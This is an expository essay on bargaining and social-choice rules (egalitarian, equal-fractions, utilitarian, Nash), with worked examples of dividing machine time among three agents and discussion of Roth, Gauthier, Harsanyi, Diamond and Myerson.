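Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, considers agents who don't know whether further options will become available. Under the egalitarian rule, they can sign an interim contract that makes everyone better off if the talks later collapse and makes no difference if they succeed. He proves that this property and three better-known properties lead to the proportional rules, which keep the agents' gains in a fixed ratio. Adding symmetry makes the gains equal. The equal-fractions rule does not always allow such a contract.

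### Levelling down

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can choose either of two projects or mix them in any proportion. One project gives them gains of (1, 0, 1) and the other gives (0, 1, 1). Any agent can also throw away part of its gain (free disposal). If the first project gets a share *p*, the gains are (*p*, 1 − *p*, 1). A and B cannot both gain more than ½, so the egalitarian rule selects (½, ½, ½). But (½, ½, 1) is also feasible, so the rule makes C discard half of its gain without helping A or B.

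Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, that a demand for equality can make some people worse off without making anyone better off. The outcome is weakly efficient because no change would help all three agents, and Kalai's axioms require only this weak form of efficiency. Without free disposal, the only feasible outcome with equal gains is (0, 0, 0), so the agents would have to give up both projects.

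Leximin avoids the problem by raising A and B to ½ and then letting C have 1, because this doesn't reduce what A and B get. Someone who values equality for its own sake can still say that (½, ½, ½) is better in one respect, but need not recommend it.

Leximin loses monotonicity as a result. Suppose new agreements become possible, so that the agents can have any gains of up to 1 each that total at most 2. This problem is symmetric, so leximin gives everyone 2/3. C's gain falls from 1 to 2/3, although all the earlier agreements are still available.

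In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), Roth used these two problems to prove that no rule for three or more agents can combine full efficiency, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. C gains 1 in every efficient outcome of the smaller problem, but efficiency and symmetry require that everyone gain 2/3 in the larger one. Each agent's ideal gain is 1 in both problems, so even restricted monotonicity forbids this drop in C's gain. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) strengthens the theorem by showing that full efficiency and restricted monotonicity conflict even without symmetry.

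Roth's theorem means that Kalai and Smorodinsky's argument does not extend to larger groups. With three agents, the equal-fractions rule can also level down, as it does in the example, where all the ideal gains are 1 and equal fractions are therefore equal gains.

In 1983, the economist Haruo Imai proposed to remedy this by applying leximin to the fractions. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) explains that Imai's version replaces restricted monotonicity with a weaker condition, which protects an agent only if the new agreements don't change the combinations of gains available to the other agents. This condition doesn't protect C in Roth's example, because A and B could previously gain at most 1 between them and can now gain 1 each.

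Giving up some monotonicity seems better than making C throw away half of its gain. C could have a full gain in the smaller problem only because this did not reduce what A and B could get. In the larger problem it does, so it is reasonable for C to get less.

### What equality can cost

Leximin allows one agent to gain more than another only if this takes nothing from the agents who gain less. In a slightly changed version of the two projects, A's gain, B's gain and one hundredth of C's gain can add up to no more than 1. If C gains 1, A and B can have 0.495 each. Leximin instead gives all three about 0.4975, so C loses about half of its gain while A and B each get about 0.0025 more.

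The effect is larger if an hour on the machine is worth only 0.1 to C. The egalitarian rule then gives C about 57 of the 60 hours, and everyone gains about 5.7. With 20 hours each, A would gain 120, B 60 and C 2. Compared with this equal split of hours, C gains about 3.7 more under the egalitarian rule and A gains about 114 less.

The equal-fractions rule reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. If C got no hours, A and B could have 30 hours each and gain 180 and 90. Giving C 20 hours therefore lowers A's gain by 60 and B's by 30, while C gains only 2.

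Moulin raises a related objection, that people should get some reward for being easy to please and equal gains give them none. Suppose five people share a radio that can play one of five stations at a time. Two of them like only one station each, a different one for each person. Each of the other three likes a different pair of the remaining three stations. Giving everyone the same amount of enjoyable music requires playing the two fussy listeners' stations for 2/7 of the time each and the others for 1/7 each, so that everyone enjoys 2/7 of the programme. If every station got a fifth of the time, the flexible listeners would enjoy 2/5 and the fussy ones 1/5.

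One reply to these objections is to give the worst-off more weight, but not absolute priority. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They have no reason to level down, because an extra half for C always has some value. They can also accept a small loss for C if it allows a large enough gain for A.

Moulin describes a family of rules of this kind. One of them minimizes the sum of 1/*g* over the agents, where *g* is an agent's gain. When C's hour is worth 0.1, this rule gives A, B and C about 35, 25 and 4.6. Compared with equal gains, C gets a little over 1 less, A about 30 more and B about 19 more. Replacing 1/*g* with 1/*g*² or a higher power gives more priority to small gains, and the rule approaches leximin as the power grows.

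The prioritarian still has to choose the power, and it is hard to see what would make one choice correct. Most prioritarians also care how well off people are overall, so they would want to know the agents' starting positions as well as their gains.

Rawls gave the worst-off absolute priority, but he measured their position by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, instead of utility. On that measure, getting little out of machine time does not entitle C to extra hours. Rawls also applied his principle to the basic institutions of a society. He thought that under just institutions, large gains for the better-off would rarely depend on small losses for the worst-off, and he did not intend the principle for abstract examples in which they do. This defends Rawls better than it defends the egalitarian bargaining rule, because an arbitrator dividing machine time may well face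 such a case.

What the utilities stand for also matters. In another of Moulin's examples, residents of a town along a single road must decide where to put a public facility. The egalitarian choice is halfway between the two residents who live farthest apart, even if 99 out of 100 people live at one end. Moulin finds this more appealing for a post office, which meets a basic need, than for a swimming pool. Similarly, giving C 57 hours would be easier to defend if C needed the machine for medical treatment, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents were more willing to compensate people for needs than for tastes.

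### Gauthier's argument from concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), offered a moral argument for equal fractions. He wanted to show that rational agents who care only about their own interests would accept moral constraints on pursuing those interests. To work out which constraints, he needed a theory of rational bargaining.

In Gauthier's account, every agent begins by claiming the most it could get from cooperation. A claims 360, B claims 180 and C claims 120. The claims are incompatible, so the agents must make concessions. Gauthier measured an agent's relative concession as

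(ideal gain − actual gain) / ideal gain.

His principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Under 10-20-30, A concedes 5/6 of its claim, B 2/3 and C 1/2. Under 20-20-20, everyone concedes 2/3. No division can bring the largest concession below 2/3, because each agent claims all 60 hours and the three conceded fractions add up to at least 2.

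Gauthier argued that a rational agent will concede if others do too, but cannot expect an equally rational agent to make a relatively larger concession than it would make itself. So if 10-20-30 is proposed, A can object that it is conceding 5/6 while C is conceding only half. Nobody can make this objection to 20-20-20. Gauthier concluded that the principle is both rational and impartial, although the agents did not aim at impartiality. He also restricted the allowable starting points so that nobody could profit from having first made the others worse off.

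Rationality alone probably cannot support this conclusion. The argument is similar to Harsanyi's defence of symmetry, and Schelling's reply that rational agents can correctly expect an unequal split also applies here.

How fair minimax relative concession is depends on how much the initial claims matter. To gain 360, A would need B and C to cooperate in return for nothing. A never had the 360 and could not reasonably expect it, so giving up that claim is hardly a sacrifice. Yet in the example with two plans, a larger claim of this kind was enough to move 20 units from B to A. Mariotti also objects that equal fractions can lead to an outcome that Suppes–Sen dominance rules out.

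### Equal fractions as a compromise

A more modest argument for equal fractions is that the rule is a compromise between equal gains and equal losses. In *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, Rachmilevitch (2011) considers an arbitrator who sees merit in both and might at least require that no agent get less than the smaller of what the egalitarian and equal-loss rules would give it. He calls this minimal equity and proves that, for two agents, the equal-fractions rule is the only scale-invariant rule that guarantees it.

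For three or more agents, Rachmilevitch concluded that no scale-invariant rule guarantees minimal equity. He wrote that it is easy to find examples in which equal fractions fail the test, but did not give one. In fact, there are no such examples when the equal-loss outcome exists. Let *e* be the gain of each agent under the egalitarian rule, *L* the loss of each agent under the equal-loss rule, and *I* the ideal gain of some agent. Mix the two outcomes, with weight *L*/(*L* + *e*) on the egalitarian one and *e*/(*L* + *e*) on the other. The agent then gains

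[*L* · *e* + *e* · (*I* − *L*)] / (*L* + *e*) = *I* · *e*/(*L* + *e*).

The mixture thus gives every agent the same fraction of its ideal gain, *e*/(*L* + *e*). Lotteries make the mixture feasible, so the equal-fractions rule gives everyone at least that much. Since an average of two amounts is never below the smaller one, minimal equity holds for any number of agents. In the machine example, *e* is 60 and *L* is 120, so the mixture is two thirds of (60, 60, 60) plus one third of (240, 60, 0), which equals (120, 60, 40).

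The equal-loss rule itself can fail with three agents. If an hour is worth 1 to C, C's ideal gain is 60. Equal losses would have to be 80, leaving C 20 below the disagreement point. C would refuse, so no acceptable outcome has equal losses, and minimal equity is undefined. This can't happen with two agents, provided that their ideal gains are calculated only from agreements that leave neither below the disagreement point.

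### Equal fractions in machine learning

Han and colleagues use equal fractions to decide how accurate a statistical model should be for different groups of people. Organisations often apply a single model to everyone, and making it more accurate for one group can make it less accurate for another. The researchers treat the groups as bargainers whose disagreement point is a crude baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. A group's gain is the reduction in its prediction error, and its ideal is the model that would be best for that group alone. Each group gets some fraction of its possible improvement, and their method, maximin relative improvement, makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

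In one test, models predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. The possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times as large for non-white workers. A model chosen to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions became worse than the baseline. A model chosen by maximin relative improvement achieved 57% for both groups. The equal-loss approach could harm a group even when there were only two, because the best model for one group may give the other worse predictions than the baseline.

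Such differences between groups are common. The researchers examined 400 combinations of a US state, a division of workers by race or sex, and a single predictor such as education. The two groups had roughly equal room for improvement in only 27% of them, so the choice of rule will often matter.

Han and colleagues favour equal fractions when groups differ greatly in how predictable they are, but suggest the egalitarian rule to those who care more about full monotonicity than about scale invariance. In the North Dakota example, however, both groups' errors concern income, so there is less reason to avoid comparing them than there is with utilities of unknown scale. If the same error does the same harm to any worker, it may be fairer to reduce the error of whichever group has the less accurate predictions, even if the two groups then achieve different fractions of their possible improvement.

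## The utilitarian rule and the role of chance

Requiring equal gains can greatly reduce the total benefit. In the machine example, it loses half of the 360 units that the three agents could have produced together. The utilitarian rule avoids this loss because it picks the agreement with the largest sum of utilities, no matter who receives them. Harsanyi's two well-known arguments for adding up utilities both start from how rational people choose under risk. A serious objection to the rule also arises from chance.

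### Why A gets every hour

An hour adds 6 to the total if A gets it, 3 if B does and 2 if C does, so the utilitarian rule gives A all 60 hours, and the gains are (360, 0, 0).

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999) that the utilitarian rule needs a common unit for the agents' utilities but not a common zero. Adding 1,000 to C's utility under every agreement raises all the totals equally, so the same agreement still has the highest total. An arbitrator can therefore add up either utilities or gains, and how well off C was beforehand makes no difference.

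A small difference in how much the agents value an hour can determine who gets all the hours. If an hour is worth 6 to A and 5.9 to B, A still gets all 60 hours and the total is 360. An equal split would give B 177 and produce a total of 357, so B loses 177 to raise the total by 3. If an hour were worth 6.1 to B, B would get everything.

This gives agents a strong reason to exaggerate. Under the utilitarian rule, C could claim that an hour is worth 7 and take all 60 hours. By contrast, C does better under the egalitarian rule by pretending to get little out of the machine.

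### Relative utilitarianism

An arbitrator who doubts that the agents' utility units are comparable can divide each agent's gain by that agent's ideal gain and add up the fractions. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten then has no effect on the result. This is the bargaining version of relative utilitarianism, which Karni and Weymark (2024) define as rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 before summing.

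In the machine example, every split that uses all 60 hours now has a total of 1, so the rule does not choose between them.

In other problems the rescaled rule does choose. Suppose A and B can carry out project X, with gains of 10 and 5, or project Y, with gains of 5 and 8. X gives A its whole ideal gain and B 5/8 of its own, for a total of 1.625. Y has a total of 1.5, so the rule picks X. Then A discovers project Z, which would give A 20 and B nothing. A's ideal gain doubles, so X now has a total of 1.125, Y has 1.25 and Z has 1. The rule switches to Y, so discovering Z reduces A's gain from 10 to 5, even though Z is not carried out. Under the equal-fractions rule, a discovery of this kind helped A at B's expense.

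Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, begin by answering the objection that it is absurd for Z to matter to the choice between X and Y. If comparisons between people can rest only on their preferences, we can learn that B prefers Y to X more strongly than A prefers X to Y only by seeing how both rank X and Y against other options. On this view, Z is evidence that moving from Y to X is a small gain by A's standards.

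Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Dhillon and Mertens weaken his conditions, mainly by allowing the strength of preferences to count, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding to Harsanyi's axioms an impartiality condition for choices in which two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares.

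These results don't show that everybody's ideal gain is equally important. If A needs the machine for medical treatment and C wants it for a game, relative utilitarianism still sets both ideal gains to 1. That may be a fair default for an arbitrator who knows only the agents' preferences, but an arbitrator who also knows what they want the machine for would be ignoring the most important fact in the case.

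### The impartial observer

When a poor person recommends an income distribution that favours the poor, it is hard to tell whether the advice is impartial. Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that it would be if the adviser did not know which position they would occupy. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the mature form of the argument, which has three premises:

- **Equal chances.** One arrangement is better for society than another if an observer with an equal chance of being each person would prefer it.
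- **Rationality.** The observer's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility.
- **Acceptance.** When the observer imagines being a particular person, the observer ranks the options as that person does.

It follows that the observer ranks arrangements by the average of the *n* people's utilities,

*W* = (*U*₁ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*.

With a fixed number of people, this is the same as ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities. In the machine example, the observer has a one-in-three chance of being each of A, B and C. The split 60-0-0 is worth 360/3 = 120 to the observer, 20-20-20 is worth about 73, and 10-20-30 is worth 60.

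The observer also has to supply the common scale. The values 6 and 2 mean that the observer is indifferent between being A with one hour and being C with three. Another observer may arrive at different values, and it's not clear what would make either of them right. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can fully adopt another person's preferences. Alice, for example, can take on some relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them. An observer who sets aside all their own preferences may no longer be a particular person.

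Rawls also had people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", but he rejected the equal probabilities. His choosers consider only the worst position, which would lead them to 10-20-30. Harsanyi thought this irrational, since a person who lived by such a rule would refuse even a tiny risk, however large the benefit. Harsanyi's equal probabilities rest on the old and disputed principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. One could instead defend them as a way of giving everyone equal weight. Mongin and Pivato object that this defense defeats the purpose of Harsanyi's argument, which was to derive as much as possible from ignorance with as few ethical assumptions as possible.

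Even if the observer's choice is rational, C can question whether it applies to C. The observer accepts a two-in-three chance of getting nothing in return for a one-in-three chance of getting 360, whereas C gets nothing and never had a chance of being A.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, published in 1955, assumes that the preferences of every individual, and of a social observer such as an arbitrator, satisfy the axioms of expected utility over lotteries. The only link between the observer's preferences and the individuals' is the Pareto principle, which requires the observer to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and to prefer one if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi proved that the observer then ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights. This argument does not require anyone to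 imagine being someone else.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a simple derivation for two people. Suppose A could gain *x* and B could gain *y*, separately or together. There are two ways to distribute these gains with a single coin toss. In a joint toss, heads gives both agents their gains and tails gives neither anything. In a split toss, heads gives only A its gain and tails gives only B its gain. Each agent has an even chance of its own gain in both cases, so both are indifferent, and the observer must be indifferent too. If *W*(*x*, *y*) is the observer's utility and *W*(0, 0) is zero, this means that

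½*W*(*x*, *y*) = ½*W*(*x*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *y*).

The observer's utility is therefore the sum of one part that depends on A's gain and another that depends on B's. When only A's gain is at stake, the observer has to rank lotteries as A does, so *W*(*x*, 0) must equal *w*_A · *x*, which is A's utility measured in some unit. The same holds for B, so *W*(*x*, *y*) = *w*_A · *x* + *w*_B · *y*.

An egalitarian can object that the observer need not be indifferent just because the agents are. After a joint toss, A and B have either both won or both lost, while a split toss always leaves one ahead. Someone who cares about equality of results therefore has a reason to prefer the joint toss, even though neither A nor B does.

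The theorem establishes a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. Every efficient outcome maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights, so the theorem alone provides very little guidance. In the machine example, weights of 1, 2 and 3 make an hour add 6 to the sum whoever gets it, so every full split is equally good. With weights in any other proportion, at least one agent gets no hours. Whatever the weights, an observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises cannot regard 20-20-20 as better than every other split, though many people would.

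Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that the weights could be unequal. He later proposed choosing the units of utility so that all the weights become 1, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no premise of the theorem justifies this. Changing the units can always make the weights equal, just as one could double the weight on A's utility and then halve A's numbers to keep the weighted total the same.

Equal weights require a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Let *U*_A(*v*) be the utility that A's scale assigns to a level of well-being *v*, with the weights already included. If A at level *w* and B at level *v* is as good as the reverse, then

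*U*_A(*w*) + *U*_B(*v*) = *U*_A(*v*) + *U*_B(*w*).

This holds for all levels only if the two utility functions differ by a constant, which does not affect the ranking. However, the principle assumes that one can tell when A and B are equally well off, so the theorem still requires interpersonal comparisons.

The Pareto principle also becomes doubtful when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose A and B consider a bet in which the winner gains 20 and the loser loses 21, and each is 60% sure of winning. Each expects to gain 0.6 · 20 − 0.4 · 21 = 3.6, so both want to bet. But the total falls by 1 whoever wins, so an arbitrator who adds up utilities would advise against it. Mongin and Pivato show that, except in trivial cases, Harsanyi's premises contradict each other if two people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities.

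### Does the sum measure well-being?

Sen objected that adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe choices between gambles, is not the same as adding up well-being. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) summarises the objection by saying that expected utility theory requires only an ordering of the options, while utilitarianism requires the sizes of the differences between them. Cubing an agent's utilities for all lotteries, if they are all positive, doesn't change how the agent ranks the lotteries. The cubed numbers lose the convenient property that a lottery's utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, but the axioms don't imply that well-being has that property.

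The difference can change which agreement is best. Suppose both agents are averse to risk, and each one's utility is the square root of its well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare giving both agents 5 units of well-being with giving one agent 10 and the other none. The total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. An observer who adds up these utilities is a prioritarian about well-being. Harsanyi established that if it is right for each person to avoid risks to their own well-being, then it is right for society to favour the worse off to a corresponding degree.

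Harsanyi rejected Sen's objection. He thought that anyone who evaluates policies by adding up these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is a utilitarian in disguise. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him by arguing that talk of amounts of well-being had no precise meaning before decision theory. She compares it to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could mean twice the height, surface area or volume. On her view, Harsanyi was free to make a vague word precise, so he did not confuse two quantities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also disagree with Sen, and argue that the theorem supports a weighted utilitarian sum.

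Greaves may be right about the word "well-being", but an arbitrator can still face a choice between two quantities. Suppose the machine treats patients and the arbitrator measures benefits in years of life. If the patients would rather have 5 years for certain than an even chance of 10 years or none, their utilities rise less and less with each extra year. Maximising their total utility then favours spreading the years evenly, while maximising total years does not. The arbitrator has to decide which total matters, whichever one is called well-being.

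### Agents who lose out

The utilitarian rule does not depend on the disagreement point. Suppose C owns a small machine worth 30 to it and must give it up to join the agreement. The outcome with the largest total is still (360, 0, 0), which leaves C 30 worse off than without a deal, so C will refuse. The usual fix is to consider only agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point. C then gets 15 hours and A gets 45. A gains 270 while B and C gain nothing, so C avoids a loss but has no reason to sign.

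Rawls raised a more general objection, often called the separateness of persons. A person can prudently endure a painful treatment now for greater benefits later, because the same person gets the benefits. The utilitarian treats a group in the same way, as if A's 360 made up for what C goes without. But C does not experience A's gain, and no single person enjoys the total.

A defender of the rule can reply that A should compensate the others. If A takes all 60 hours in the original example and pays B and C an amount worth 120 to each, everyone gains 120, twice as much as under the egalitarian rule without payments. This assumes that the agents can pay each other and that money is worth the same to all of them. When both are true, it is wasteful to give C hours instead of cash. But B and C benefit only if A actually pays, and the total is 360 either way, so the reason to require payment has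 to come from another principle.

Another reply is that extra resources usually do less good the more someone already has. As Blackorby and colleagues note, a utilitarian does not care how a fixed total of utility is distributed, but can still care about inequality of income. If all three agents valued hours equally, and each extra hour was worth less than the last, the utilitarian rule would choose 20-20-20.

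This reply is weaker when the agents differ. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 6, 3 and 2 times the square root of their hours. Maximizing total utility gives A about 44 hours, B 11 and C 5. Everybody now gets something, but A gains about 40 units of utility and C only about 4. With an equal split of the hours, they would gain about 27 and 9. The agent who gets less out of each hour also gets fewer hours, which is especially hard to defend if a disability is why they get less out of each hour.

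A third reply is that the utilitarian rule can benefit everyone over many cases. If the agents meet every week and chance decides each time who values an hour at 6, 3 or 2, the utilitarian rule gives each of them all 60 hours about a third of the time. Each then gains 120 a week on average, compared with 60 under the egalitarian rule, so all three would do better to adopt the utilitarian rule as a standing policy. But the agents have to meet often enough for the luck to even out, and the roles have to change, because C would never get the machine if an hour were worth 2 to C every week.

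### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the utilitarian rule leaves out a kind of fairness that chance can provide. In his example, a government has one indivisible good to give to A or B, who are alike in every relevant respect. It can give the good to A, which yields utilities of (1, 0), or toss a fair coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Total utility is 1 in every case, so the utilitarian rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake".

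He concluded that society's preferences should not have to obey expected utility theory. Under that theory, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, any lottery between them is just as good as either. Mongin and Pivato point out that the problem isn't confined to utilitarians. Leximin, applied to the final results, also ranks the toss equal to giving the good to A, since one agent ends up with 1 and the other with 0 either way.

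Courts have sometimes agreed with Diamond. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guard against partiality. A utilitarian can count the protection against partiality as a benefit, since favouritism has bad effects, but the equal footing itself adds nothing to total welfare.

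Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is a reason to doubt that those standards apply to society. Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Nobody thinks that redistributing everyone's genes at random would be an improvement. According to this argument, if A and B could each have been born in the other's place, B has already had a fair chance.

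Epstein and Segal agree that there is no reason to redistribute genes, but not that natural chance can always replace a lottery. They imagine two people who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue, and one of them must go to war. If a law made before they were born drafts the green-eyed person, the chance that determined their eye colour might count as a lottery. If there was no such law and society still considers their claims equal, it should draw lots. This seems right, because without such a limit Harsanyi's reply would also excuse an arbitrator who always favours the tallest agent, since height is a matter of luck too.

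Another worry is that the government would never stop tossing the coin. If A wins, the government again faces a choice between giving the good to A and tossing a coin, and the argument for tossing seems as good as before. Epstein and Segal answer that B has now had an equal chance and lost, so the claims are no longer equal. This answer requires the government to take account of outcomes that could have happened but did not, which expected utility theory does not allow.

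### Before or after the toss

If a chance event is still to come, an arbitrator can equalize the agents' prospects before it or their results after it. Suppose two agents share 60 hours on the machine, and a fair coin will decide which of them values an hour at 6 and which at 3.

An egalitarian arbitrator who waits until after the toss gives 20 hours to the agent who values each hour at 6 and 40 to the other, so that each gains 120. An arbitrator who equalises expected gains before the toss can do better by promising all 60 hours to whoever turns out to value them more. Each agent then has an even chance of gaining 360, so each has an expected gain of 180. No plan can give both agents a higher expected gain, because 60 hours never produce more than 360 in total.

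The utilitarian rule chooses this same plan before and after the toss. The Nash and equal-fractions rules split the hours equally if applied after the toss, for gains of 180 and 90, but if applied before it, they choose the plan with the larger expected gain of 180 each.

| Rule | Gains if the agents wait | Expected gain of each if they wait | Expected gain of each if they agree first |
|---|---|---|---|
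| Utilitarian | 360 and 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Egalitarian | 120 and 120 | 120 | 180 |
| Equal-fractions, Nash | 180 and 90 | 135 | 180 |

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that this independence of timing is special to utilitarian rules. Let *S* and *T* be the two bargaining problems that the agents may face, and let *F* be the rule. If a fair coin decides between the problems, then the expected gains that the agents can reach by planning ahead are the averages of an outcome in *S* and an outcome in *T*. Myerson's linearity condition requires that

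*F*(½*S* + ½*T*) = ½*F*(*S*) + ½*F*(*T*),

and likewise for any other probabilities, so it makes no difference when the agents apply the rule. His first theorem is that an efficient rule with this property must be utilitarian, possibly with unequal weights.

The second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, which requires only that nobody expect to lose by agreeing early. In the formula, the equals sign becomes "at least as large for every agent". Myerson also assumed that a rule's choice stays the same when agreements it would not have chosen are removed. Efficient rules that meet these conditions are either utilitarian or egalitarian, again allowing for weights. The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity in the example because 180 is more than 120. The Nash rule does too, but it fails in other problems, where some agent would do better to wait until the uncertainty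 is over.

Both agents in the example would choose 180 over 120 before the toss, so an arbitrator who insists on equal results would impose a result that neither wants. That is a strong reason to judge the plan in advance, provided the agents have agreed on the odds. But judging it this way means accepting that one of them will end up with nothing. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives A 3 and B 1 for certain, and another gives 4 to one of them at random and nothing to the other. The lottery makes their prospects equal but their results much more unequal. The two policies are equally good under the utilitarian rule, because the total is always 4.

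Planning ahead also works only if the plan is binding. Epstein and Segal describe two people who toss a coin for an indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and who also have two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both together are worth 3. If society maximises the product of their expected utilities before the toss, it should give each person one unit of money, so the winner ends up with 12 and the loser with 2. But if society maximises the product again after the toss, it will give the loser both units, since 10 · 3 is more than 12 · 2. Each person's expected utility before the toss then falls from 7 to 6.5. To keep the original plan, society has to give the winner's utility extra weight after the toss, which may look odd to someone who arrives only then.

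## The Nash rule and the choice between rules

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules divide the machine's time in opposite ways. The Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains, gives a division between theirs and needs no common scale. In the machine example, the product is 6*a* · 3*b* · 2*c* = 36*abc*. With 60 hours to divide, this is largest when *a*, *b* and *c* are equal, so each agent gets 20 hours and the gains are 120, 60 and 40. Their product is 288,000, compared with 216,000 for the egalitarian division, 10-20-30. The product for the utilitarian division, 60-0-0, is zero, as it is whenever any agent gains nothing.

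### Why the axioms lead to a product

Nash derived the idea of multiplying gains from weak efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this fourth axiom, if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

His proof concerns two agents. Take the agreement with the largest product and choose units in which both agents gain 1 there. No feasible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, with gains *x* and *y*. The agents could hold a lottery that yields (*x*, *y*) with a small probability *p* and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected gains would be

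[1 + *p*(*x* − 1)] · [1 + *p*(*y* − 1)] = 1 + *p*(*x* + *y* − 2) + *p*²(*x* − 1)(*y* − 1).

If *x* + *y* is more than 2, this product is above 1 when *p* is small enough, which contradicts the assumption that 1 was the largest product.

We now add agreements until the problem is symmetric, while keeping the sum of the gains at 2 or less. Symmetry and efficiency then require (1, 1). This agreement is still available when we remove the added ones, so independence requires the same choice in the problem without them. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units. The same argument works for three agents, with a limit of 3 on the sum.

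The machine example doesn't need the fourth axiom, independence, because rescaling the utilities already makes the problem symmetric. Independence matters when no rescaling would make the agents interchangeable.

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) describes the same rule in terms of percentages. A transfer is justified if it raises one agent's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers another's. Moving from 10-20-30 to 20-20-20 doubles A's gain and cuts C's by a third, so the transfer is justified. Going on to 30-20-10 would raise A's gain by 50% and lower C's by 50%, so that transfer is not justified. At the Nash outcome, the percentage changes in the agents' gains from switching to any other agreement add up to zero or less.

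Percentages remove the need to compare units, but using them also discards information that an arbitrator may have. Raising A's gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising C's from 100 to 200, even if both gains are measured in years of life.

The Nash rule also has support that doesn't depend on its axioms. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that when two bargainers take turns making offers, their equilibrium approaches the Nash outcome as they become extremely patient. This makes the Nash outcome a reasonable forecast for patient equals, but doesn't by itself show that the outcome is fair.

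*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) gives the rule a more ethical role, as a formal version of contractualism, the view that morality rests on what people could agree to. Unlike the utilitarian sum, the product depends on the disagreement point. The paper considers this a minor extra assumption, since someone who can assign utilities to the available actions can also assign one to doing nothing. That may be enough to measure the disagreement point, but it does not prevent an agent from improving its share by threatening to make disagreement worse for the others.

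### Equal gains and the largest total at once

If we divide A's gains by 120, B's by 60 and C's by 40, the Nash outcome becomes (1, 1, 1). An hour is then worth 1/20 to every agent, so the gains from any full split add up to 3. In these units, 20-20-20 gives everyone the same gain and has the largest possible total. An egalitarian and a utilitarian could both recommend it, although the utilitarian would rate any other full split just as highly.

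That tie disappears if each extra hour is worth less than the last. Suppose the gains are 6, 3 and 2 times the square root of the hours. The Nash rule still gives 20-20-20. If we choose units in which everyone gains 1 there, the total is √(*a*/20) + √(*b*/20) + √(*c*/20), which reaches its maximum of 3 only at the equal split.

Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi (1959) with this kind of rescaling and Shapley (1969) with a more general result. At the Nash outcome, the same weights can thus achieve both of Shapley's aims, the largest total and an equitable division.

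This elegant property is weak evidence that the outcome is fair, because the weights come from the outcome itself. Dividing A's utility by 120 and C's by 40 makes one unit of C's utility count as much as three of A's, and the only reason to do so is that A gains three times as much as C under the Nash rule. If the arbitrator already knows that 6, 3 and 2 are on a common scale, the new units misrepresent what the agents gain.

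For two agents, a better reason to call the Nash rule a compromise doesn't depend on choosing special units. According to Rachmilevitch, the rule guarantees each agent at least the smaller of what the egalitarian and utilitarian rules would give it, and no other continuous scale-invariant rule does this. (Continuity means that a slight change in the problem changes the outcome only slightly.) An agent who complains about a Nash outcome would therefore have done no better under at least one of those two rules.

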